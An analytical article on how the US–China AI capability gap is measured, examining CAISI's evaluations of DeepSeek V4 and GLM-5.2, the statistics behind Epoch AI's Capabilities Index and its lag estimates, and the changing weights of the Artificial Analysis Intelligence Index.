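Converting each score to log-odds before averaging would nearly erase the gap. V4's lead on OTIS-AIME, 97 percent to 92, would then be the largest difference on any test, though 5 percent of 30 problems is only a problem and a half. Opus 4.6 would be ahead by 10 Elo points if benchmarks were weighted equally and by 41 if domains were. CAISI's fit, as in the invented example, gives scores near the maximum little influence. In a one-parameter model, the information in a result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.22 for V4's 32 percent on the hacking test and 0.04 for 96 percent on a mathematics contest, so the hacking result has almost six times the influence for the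 same weight. (This treats all tasks within a test as equally hard.) The effective weight of mathematics is therefore much smaller than its nominal weight of one fifth.

CAISI's rating therefore mostly reflects hacking, programming and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek's own results suggest that a harder mathematics test would have shown a gap. On Apex, a set of very hard problems, V4 scored 38 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 54 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61, but V4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, which scored 35.

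### Hidden tests and an interested government

Critics object that an American agency found American models far ahead, partly on tests that outsiders can't inspect. The agency does have a stake in the result. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, began publishing evaluations of Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's press release for an earlier round, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its NIST page lists ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its tasks.

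CAISI replies that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing how V4 did on them. The set includes two tests that CAISI describes as held-out and uncontaminated, meaning models should not have seen their questions in training. One is PortBench, CAISI's own non-public benchmark. The other is ARC-AGI-2, with questions from the ARC Prize Foundation's non-public set, which is called "semi-private" because some outside parties may have seen it.

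Fixing the tests in advance rules out one kind of bias but not all. An agency that already expects Chinese models to be weak at hacking can commit beforehand to giving hacking tests a fifth of the weight. The commitment also doesn't cover CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's, which sets the tests DeepSeek chose beside tests from CAISI's own suite on which V4 lagged. This selection makes the contrast as sharp as possible. The eight-month figure comes from the full suite.

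Most of the gap remains without the scores that only the US government can check, so the complaint about secrecy applies to only a small part of it. Of the three tests with the largest gaps, PortBench is the only one that CAISI both built and keeps private. CAISI's July report describes the hacking benchmark as public, and anyone with enough hardware can download V4 and run the benchmark on it. Leaving out PortBench lowers the average gap from 14.4 to 12.0 points when benchmarks are weighted equally, and from 20.0 to 17.3 when domains are weighted equally.

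The evidence that DeepSeek trained towards public tests is weaker than CAISI's contrast suggests. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. Preparing for the public test could produce that difference, but OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as V4 on both tests, with 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, compared with V4's 74 and 44. The two American models in the table also differ by only 2 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 18 on PortBench, so PortBench seems to separate models more widely, whoever made them. The largest gap, 39 points, is on the public hacking test. Training on public questions may have contributed to V4's scores, but weakness at long, difficult tasks would produce much the same pattern.

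The way CAISI ran the tests gives some reason to trust it. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, about 90 percent. It also published a result in DeepSeek's favour, finding that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In the earlier round, it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable American ones.

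DeepSeek reports SWE-Bench Verified scores of 80.6 percent for V4 and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI got 74 and 79. Models work on the benchmark's bugs through an agent scaffold, software that lets them run commands and edit files. CAISI says its scores tend to be lower because of differences in scaffold, instructions and token budget. DeepSeek used its own scaffold, whereas CAISI gave every model the same general-purpose one, and this choice widens the gap from 0.2 points to 5. The common scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what V4 can do in the setup its developer built for it.

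CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". NIST's news list through early December 2026 doesn't include one, although the July report explains a few more steps.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4 above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek infers from these results that V4 trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months.

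CAISI's summary makes its disagreement with DeepSeek look larger than it is. According to CAISI, V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, in DeepSeek's data. That is a fair reading of the scores, but DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of 3 to 6 months. Readers who see only CAISI's page will compare CAISI's eight-month estimate with a two-month gap instead.

The two estimates also cover different things. DeepSeek's covers reasoning, where CAISI's table also shows small gaps, except on ARC-AGI-2. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, DeepSeek reports that V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5 in its internal evaluation. Anthropic released those models in September and November 2025, about seven and five months before V4. DeepSeek's own evidence therefore suggests a lag of five to seven months on the kind of work where CAISI found large gaps,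 which is much closer to CAISI's eight months than the headline figures are.

DeepSeek's choice of tests was no more neutral than a government's would be. Its main table has 22 rows, including one for a test of factual knowledge in Chinese but none for hacking or for abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. Still, of the 17 rows where GPT-5.4 has a score, V4 beats it in six, ties it in one and loses in ten.

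The choice of rivals affects how close V4 looks more than it affects the lag. DeepSeek compared V4 with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by the time V4 came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI GPT-5.5. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article on the release, argues that V4 was near the frontier on April 1 but a generation behind it by April 23. Newer rivals immediately widen the gap in points, but they don't change the date when American models first reached V4's level.

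### GLM-5.2 in July

CAISI's next overall comparison was of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI doesn't state a lag in months, but the release dates are six months apart. This difference doesn't establish that China narrowed the gap from eight months to six between April and June.

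The tests had changed by July. The new results table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, so it has no abstract-reasoning domain, and it includes a second hacking test, ExploitBench. The overall fit used the nine benchmarks in the table and six older ones, none of which measures abstract reasoning. CAISI doesn't say how it weighted the domains this time. With equal weights, each of the four remaining domains would count for a quarter instead of a fifth.

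The effect on a simple average is large. The table shows the gap to GPT-5.5, with all domains weighted equally, as the tests and the Chinese model change one at a time.

| Chinese model | Tests | Gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | May's nine | 20.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | May's nine without ARC-AGI-2 | 16.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | the same eight | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | the same eight plus ExploitBench | 12.9 |

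The gap seems to fall by 7.1 points from May to July, but only 2.2 of those points come from replacing V4 with GLM-5.2. Dropping the puzzles accounts for 3.4 points, and adding the second hacking test accounts for 1.5.

Even the 2.2 points come mostly from one test. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond, while CAISI had estimated V4's score at 32 percent from part of the test. The two models are within about 2 points of each other on each of the other seven shared tests, and V4 is ahead on two, including PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the 60 percent of the older Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

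Dropping ARC-AGI-2 may have had the opposite effect on the lag in months. The best American scores in May's table were 63 percent for the February model and 79 percent for the April one. If scores had been rising at that pace for a while, American models passed V4's 46 percent around the end of 2025, only four or five months before V4's release. V4's lag on this test would then be shorter than its overall lag of eight months, even though it was far behind in points. Removing the test would shrink the gap in points and, if anything, lengthen the lag. The missing domain therefore doesn't show that the improvement from eight months to six is an artefact, but it does mean that nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real without refitting V4 and GLM-5.2 on the same tests. The July table has no ratings for either model.

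Small changes in procedure also affect the scores. CAISI ran the mathematics contests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That difference is several times the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where GLM-5.2 trails by an average of about 1 point.

### Trend lines and their bands

In the July report, CAISI counts a model as frontier if it is rated higher than every earlier model from the same country. It fits a straight trend line to each country's frontier models since OpenAI's o1, which it treats as the first reasoning model. It uses least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' lines, so it changes from month to month if the lines aren't parallel.

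The shaded areas around the lines are 95 percent Working–Hotelling bands. At date x, the band extends above and below the fitted line by

W × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here n is the number of frontier models, xᵢ are their release dates, x̄ is the average date and s measures how far the ratings scatter around the line. The multiplier W gives the band a 95 percent chance of containing the whole true line. With ten models, W is 2.99, compared with 2.31 for an interval that covers the line at only one date, so the band is about 30 percent wider. It is narrowest in the middle of the period and widens towards both ends, including the latest date, which readers usually care about most.

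This kind of band shows which straight lines are compatible with the ratings. It doesn't show what the next model's rating will be, since individual models scatter around the line, and it doesn't account for a different choice of tests. CAISI fits a separate statistical model for the hacking ratings, which can be based on very few tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a wider interval because its rating comes from a single benchmark.

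The formula for the band also assumes that errors around the line are independent, which is doubtful because a model counts as frontier and enters the fit only if it scores higher than all its predecessors. A model that CAISI happens to overrate is more likely to qualify, and it then keeps out later models that are slightly better but rated correctly. With few models per country, one such case could noticeably move the end of a line. CAISI gives no margin of error for the eight-month gap, and the bands can't simply be used as one, because the gap is a horizontal distance that depends on the errors in both lines and the slope of the American line.

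## The seven-month average gap in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's seven-month gap is an average over about three years, so it is a different kind of finding from CAISI's eight-month gap, which described one Chinese model in one month. The average comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which started in autumn 2025 with 39 benchmarks and now uses 41.

### Linking tests that few models share

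Most of the table of scores behind the index is empty. Three mathematics tests from Epoch AI's early data show how the index can still compare models that never took the same test. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has problems close to research level. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, scored 70 percent on GSM8K and had no score on the other two. GPT-5 scored 87 percent on OTIS Mock AIME and 25 percent on FrontierMath, but had no score on GSM8K.

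Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 can be compared indirectly, through other models' scores. GPT-4o mini solved 91 percent of GSM8K but 7 percent of OTIS Mock AIME, so the competition test must be much harder. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 69 percent of OTIS Mock AIME and 7 percent of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder still. A statistical fit to all such comparisons at once put Llama 2-70B at 117 and GPT-5 at 150.

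Some benchmarks are only weakly linked by models that took both. Only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and none scored above 7 percent on OTIS Mock AIME. Scores that low show that it is the harder test but give little information about how much harder. The estimated distance between 2023 and 2025 models therefore depends on the other benchmarks between these two.

The equation gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

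expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Apart from the slope, Epoch AI's version differs from CAISI's mainly in that it fits overall scores on each benchmark instead of results on single tasks. Ho and colleagues chose overall scores because results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

### Weights that nobody set by hand

Epoch AI gives more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal", and it leaves the fit to determine which those are. From the equation and the way Epoch AI models noise, one can work out that a test's influence on a model's capability estimate is roughly proportional to

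α² × p(1 − p) / σ².

Here p is the expected score, and σ measures how widely actual scores on that test scatter around the curve. Epoch AI illustrates the slopes with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. The table extends the example to higher capabilities and adds the relative influence of the two tests, assuming their scores scatter equally.

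| Capability | Expected score, WeirdML | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Influence of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 5.3 |
| 145 | 49% | 48% | 6.9 |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 5.7 |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 1.6 |
| 170 | 88% | 99% | 0.4 |

ARC-AGI has almost seven times as much influence as WeirdML on the rating of a model at 145, but less than half as much on the rating of a model at 170. If a follower is at 145 and the leader is at 160, different mixtures of tests determine their ratings. An average of percentages has its faults, but it uses the same weights for both models.

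A benchmark gets little weight if it measures a skill that does not rise and fall with the others, because its scores fit the curve badly and give it a shallow slope or a large scatter term, σ. The equation therefore treats a distinct skill the same way as random error. That is sensible in an index of general capability, but the tests on which two countries' models differ in an unusual way will tend to count least.

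People still choose which benchmarks to include, and that choice also affects the weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. FrontierMath already enters the data as two benchmarks, one for its first three tiers of problems and one for the fourth. This counts research mathematics twice, though the split isn't arbitrary, because the tiers differ in difficulty.

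### Anchors, entry rule and fitting

The index fixes its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so their scores have no margin of error. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. If new results raise the underlying estimate for GPT-5, the index still shows 150, and models between the anchors lose points even though nobody has retested them.

The index includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of where a model belongs on the scale, but once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those outside the range.

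Epoch AI originally fitted the index by least squares and estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the scores and refitting. The current Bayesian version starts from loose assumptions about every capability, difficulty and slope, then calculates which values are plausible given the scores. A model's rating is the average of its plausible capability values, and its 90 percent interval runs from their 5th to 95th percentile.

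The change also gives more weight to small differences in scores near 0 and 100 percent, because the Bayesian version assumes less noise there. In the old fit, a test on which a model was expected to score 95 percent had under 4 percent of the influence it would have had at an expected score of 50 percent. In the new fit it has 19 percent, so nearly saturated tests still don't count for much. The lag figures below come from before the change or from analyses that still used resampling.

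### From points to months

Epoch AI measures the gap in months by calculating a lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting models within one index point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. From 2023, using scores up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

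One advantage of measuring the gap in months rather than points is that the scale only has to put the models in the right order, apart from the one-point allowance for ties. Stretching or bending the scale would change every gap in points, but it would not change the dates if the models stayed in the same order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that questions about the pace of progress need a scale that is linear in capability, and that existing scales may only get the order right.

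Because of that allowance, a tiny change in one score can change the measured lag by more than a month. When DeepSeek released V3.2 on December 1, 2025, Epoch AI's scores at the time showed that no Chinese model had caught up with OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, so the lag was seven and a half months. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores put V3.2 at 146.47 and o3 at 147.06, which counts as a tie. The lag on December 1 is then measured from the next American model to take the lead, o3-pro, which was released on June 10 and scored 147.51. That makes it 5.7 months. o3-pro is outside the allowance by only 0.04 points. If its score were 0.05 lower, V3.2 would tie with it too, the next model ahead would be GPT-5, and the lag would be under four months.

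Averaging over many days smooths out such jumps, but it also mixes different periods. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at or near the top for about a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run". The first Chinese model to match it appeared in May 2024, which accounts for the 14-month maximum lag. While the American frontier barely moved, the lag grew by a day every day, even though Chinese developers were catching up fast. Between early September 2023 and May 2024, the best Chinese model went from 24 points behind to 3 points behind on the September 2026 scores, while the lag rose from six months to 14.

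More recent lags were shorter, averaging about five months between January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and mid-July 2026, just before Moonshot released Kimi K3. This average comes from applying Epoch AI's rule to its September 2026 scores. By the same scores, the lag was only 34 days when R1 came out, because OpenAI had released o1 on December 17, 2024. Epoch AI's published minimum of four months would fit if Epoch AI dated o1 from its September 2024 preview, which would raise the recent average to about five and a half months.

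The index and CAISI's evaluation give similar results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The index rates it 149.2, just below the 150 of GPT-5, the American model CAISI matched it with. V4 was eight and a half months behind on its release date, or six and a half with the allowance for ties. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had slightly higher ratings that day, so China's lag on the index was about five months. Two testers can therefore agree on a model and still publish different lags for its country.

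### Three months, then four, for open models

Epoch AI has used the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average gap of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and rounded the average down to three months in its headline. The average gap in index points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

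Epoch AI describes the gap as slightly larger than before. The increase may be half a month, well inside the first estimate's interval, and the method also changed. The first estimate averaged over index values, measuring how long open models took to reach each level that closed models had reached, while the second averaged over days.

The rule for ties affects the average lag more than the passage of time does. In the 2026 analysis, an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the resampled fits. If the open model needed the higher rating outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The 5 percent rule is a reasonable way to avoid treating noise as a gap, but it shortens the lag of models that have been tested less, because a model with a wide interval beats a stronger rival in 5 percent of resamples more easily than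 a thoroughly tested one does.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI writes that the gap between countries "closely resembles" the one between open and closed models. Yet up to the end of 2025, the gap between countries averaged seven months and the gap between open and closed models averaged 3.5. Part of the difference arises because open-weight models include American ones. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, so the open-weight gap fell to zero while China was still behind. The two averages are also calculated differently and treat ties differently, which probably accounts for some of the rest.

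### How uncertain one gap is

In the data used for the seven-month average, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 (interval 141.0 to 147.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (interval 148.8 to 157.2). The two models came out ten days apart in December 2025. The gap between them is 7.4 points, or 6.4 months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

The intervals do not overlap, so GPT-5.2 was almost certainly ahead. How far ahead is much less clear. Comparing the nearest ends of the intervals gives 1.6 points, or about six weeks, and comparing the farthest ends gives 16.2 points, or 14 months. Both comparisons are too extreme, because they require two large errors in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, one can combine them by adding their squares and taking the root, which gives a range of 3.3 to 13.7 points:

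| Scores | Gap in points | Gap in months | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 to 11.8 |
| September 2026 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.1 to 7.9 |

The errors are probably not independent. Two models tested on many of the same benchmarks share any error in the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks, which would make the true range narrower. Epoch AI handles this properly in its 2026 comparison of open and closed models by comparing both models within each resampled fit. Even so, when the gap between two models was given as "six months" in December 2025, the true gap could have been anywhere from about three months to most of a year. By September 2026, more test results had narrowed the range considerably.

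The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast scores rise. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models gain 6 points a year, and at that pace 7.4 points would equal 15 months.

A model's time horizon, the length of task it can manage, makes index points a little more concrete. Epoch AI found that when the index started, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the 7.4-point gap would mean GPT-5.2 could manage tasks almost three times as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 could.

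### Why o3 moved three points closer to GPT-5

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared its 7-point average gap to the distance between o3 and GPT-5. In its later scores, those two models are only about 3 points apart.

| Scores | o3 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, o3 (high) and GPT-5 (medium) | 144.2 | 150.0 | 5.8 |
| October 2025, both at high | 144.2 | 148.5 | 4.3 |
| December 2025 | 146.8 | 150.0 | 3.2 |
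| May 2026 | 147.3 | 150.0 | 2.7 |
| September 2026 | 147.1 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

The seven-month figure was imprecise, since the scores published with it give a gap of 5.8 months. "High" and "medium" are settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. In October, Epoch AI rated each setting as if it were a separate model, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* confirms that the upper anchor was GPT-5 at medium. Medium got a higher rating than high, even though GPT-5 did better at high on OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. The likely reason is that the two settings were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

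Epoch AI then changed the index to use each model's best result across all settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*. The later scores support this, because o3 has the same rating at its low, medium and high settings.

The choice of anchor explains part of the shift. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 (high) to 150 in October, o3 would have scored 145.3 and the gap would have been about 4.7 points. The rest must come from pooling the settings and adding new results, and separating those two effects would require refitting the index. The Bayesian method did not cause the shift, because the gap was already down to 2.7 points in May 2026, when Epoch AI still used resampling. Ho and colleagues, who used least squares, also rated the two models close together. Their ratings of 2.51 and 2.65 are on a different scale, but they convert to a gap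 of 3.3 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

So a refit in the broad sense explains the change, and neither model got better or worse. Epoch AI warns that ratings "may shift slightly" as new data arrive, but a 3-point change is large when the average gap between open and closed models is 7 or 8 points. At 14 points a year, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 shrank from five months to two and a half, though the models were released just under four months apart.

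### One ability or several

The index relies on the assumption that each model has a single capability. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they wanted to find out whether the simplest version would still be informative. Most of the evidence indicates that it is, at least across the whole field.

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. One passage of the analysis swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities, the second figure would probably be much further below the first. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but this is partly circular because each benchmark helps determine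 the index.

Some of these correlations depend on very few models, since Epoch AI required only five in common between two benchmarks. Two unrelated tests taken by five models would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Epoch AI also points out that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, so they are weak evidence about close rivals.

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) split the index's data into uncorrelated components, much as Sha and Zhao did for the Open LLM Leaderboard, to see what the common factor leaves out. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half of the variance. The second was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. Models scored high on it if they did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly on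 vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence that the common factor comes from developers working on many separate abilities at once rather than from one underlying ability. The method may have hidden some specialization, because Burnham filled in missing scores using those of the most similar models, which can make a model look more like them than it is.

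Other analysts have found more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. Using more dimensions also causes problems. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside rebuild of the index, includes human test-takers and forecasts when AI will overtake them. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the forecast dates by a few months to years.

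Even a small second dimension could affect the US-China lag, because the lag depends on which American models set the record. In the September 2026 scores, 13 reasoning models had taken the lead on release, of which ten were OpenAI's and one was Anthropic's. If the index had included more agentic tests, Claude models might have set more of the records, on different dates, and the lag of Chinese models would have been measured from those dates instead.

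#### Robustness checks

Ho and colleagues refitted their model on 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median pace of the frontier was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 for the full set, and 95 percent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the trend estimate, but they did not report how much the gap between any two rivals changed. The overall order can be stable even when the lead is not, as happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

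A straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. More than a thousand scores were therefore not enough to determine whether log-odds or percentage points are the better scale.

Ho and colleagues also checked for benchmark gaming, which would matter more for the lag. They rated models separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks that they don't. Ratings were 0.12 units, or about 3 index points, higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is also an average over all models, so it doesn't show whether Chinese or open-weight developers gain more from the reported benchmarks than American ones do.

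#### Indices for single domains

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the tests in one domain. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a general 160. (A cyber version works differently and adds tests that the general index lacks.)

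These domain-specific versions can show that a follower is closer in mathematics than in software, but not which domain is advancing faster, because Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every domain. If GPT-5 improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice as much in mathematics as in software, the two models would still be 20 points apart in both. A 7-point gap in either domain is about a third of the distance between those models, but it may represent different amounts of progress in each.

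### What the index misses

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, which measures a broad ability instead of particular skills, and accepts that a highly specialized model may get a low rating despite being excellent in its field. It answers the objection that developers report only flattering scores by saying that results from its own test runs and independent leaderboards are published whatever they show. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and some of its researchers co-wrote it, so a company whose models appear on the index helped design it. Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product. The code is public, so outsiders can check the fit for favouritism.

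Epoch AI states several limitations, including two that would make the published gap between open and closed models too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Companies that develop closed models also don't always release their most capable ones, and the index doesn't include unreleased models.

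Missing scores can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that this was probably true of the current gap, because open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had too few results for a rating and were likely to beat DeepSeek's R1 from May. gpt-oss-120b later rated below R1, but the gap had indeed looked too large, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released in July 2025, was still unrated. It later got a rating about 3 points above R1's.

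## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its changes of version

Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to determine how much each test counts, and it can keep old tests in the fit after the best models have mastered them. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, instead sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand and removes a test once it no longer separates the leading models. The index changed versions so often in 2026 that the gap between two models changed repeatedly while the models themselves stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 by 3 points in August, 7 in September and 12 in November.

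### Nine tests in four categories

The index is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1, from November 2026:

| Category | Test | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
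| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks through a command line | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks through a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: accuracy 10%, not making answers up 5% | 15% |
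| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

The tests are mostly text-based, and they are in English, so a model's skill in Chinese doesn't affect its score. Artificial Analysis has begun using version 5.0.2, which includes a newer release of Terminal-Bench.

### Putting a rating into an average of percentages

Eight of the nine tests produce something like a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-type rating. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and choose the better one, and results from a checklist also enter the rating. To average this with the other tests, Artificial Analysis converts a rating R into

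score = (R − 500) / 2000,

and counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its medium setting anchors the scale at 1,000. That gives it a score of 0.25, or 3.75 of the 15 index points available.

A lead of 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.05 to the score and, at a weight of 15 percent, 0.75 points to the index. A lead of 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at a weight of 10 percent, adds 1.0 point. The formula therefore sets how much winning comparisons counts relative to completing tasks, and the data don't determine what that ratio should be. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, every rating point would count double, as if AA-Briefcase had a weight of 30 percent.

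In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the older GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called a substantial gain, and by 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The AA-Briefcase lead added 0.64 points to the index gap between the two models, and the Terminal-Bench lead added 1.92. Terminal-Bench contributed three times as much to the gap even though its nominal weight is two-thirds of AA-Briefcase's.

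The conversion also mixes two scales, because AA-Briefcase enters the average in log-odds and the other tests in percentage points. Under the plain Elo formula, a model would need to beat GPT-5.5 at odds of about 5,600 to 1 to earn all 15 points, so in practice the highest possible index score is well below 100. Artificial Analysis says it may change the constants as models improve, which would change the gaps again without any new test.

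The judges are another possible source of bias in a comparison between countries. Artificial Analysis draws them from a panel of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit any tendency to favour a model's own family. This limits favouritism among the three American companies' models, but it can't remove a bias that all three judges share. There is some evidence that the problem is small. Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026) reports that extensive checks found no self-preference when a single Gemini model judged an earlier test of office work.

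### From version 3.0 to version 5.0.1

| Version | Start | Main changes | Agents / coding / science / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Adds two tests of AI agents, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom | no such categories |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Adds GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; drops MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Drops IFBench; harder versions of three agent tests | 34 / 24 / 24 / 18 |
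| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New graders for three tests | unchanged |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Adds AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; drops GPQA Diamond | 30 / 20 / 20 / 30 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaces 2.1; AutomationBench-AA replaces τ³-Banking | unchanged |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Adds FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond; drops GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
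| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | New grading of CritPt | unchanged |

Two further patches in September, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, changed the judges and the way Artificial Analysis fits ratings. In version 5.0 the "agents" category became "knowledge work".

The index no longer includes any of the ten tests from version 3.0, though it has successors to Terminal-Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis dropped several of them, including IFBench in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), citing saturation. But saturation can't explain all the changes. GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, had the largest weight in June, at 20 percent, but was down to 10 percent in September and gone in October.

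Private tests, whose tasks or answers outsiders can't see, made up 18 percent of the index's weight in version 4.1, 40 percent in 4.2 and 45 percent in 4.3. Artificial Analysis increased their share to make the index harder to game.

Changes to grading can also affect scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced three older AI graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and moved to a corrected release of τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 at the time was only slightly larger.

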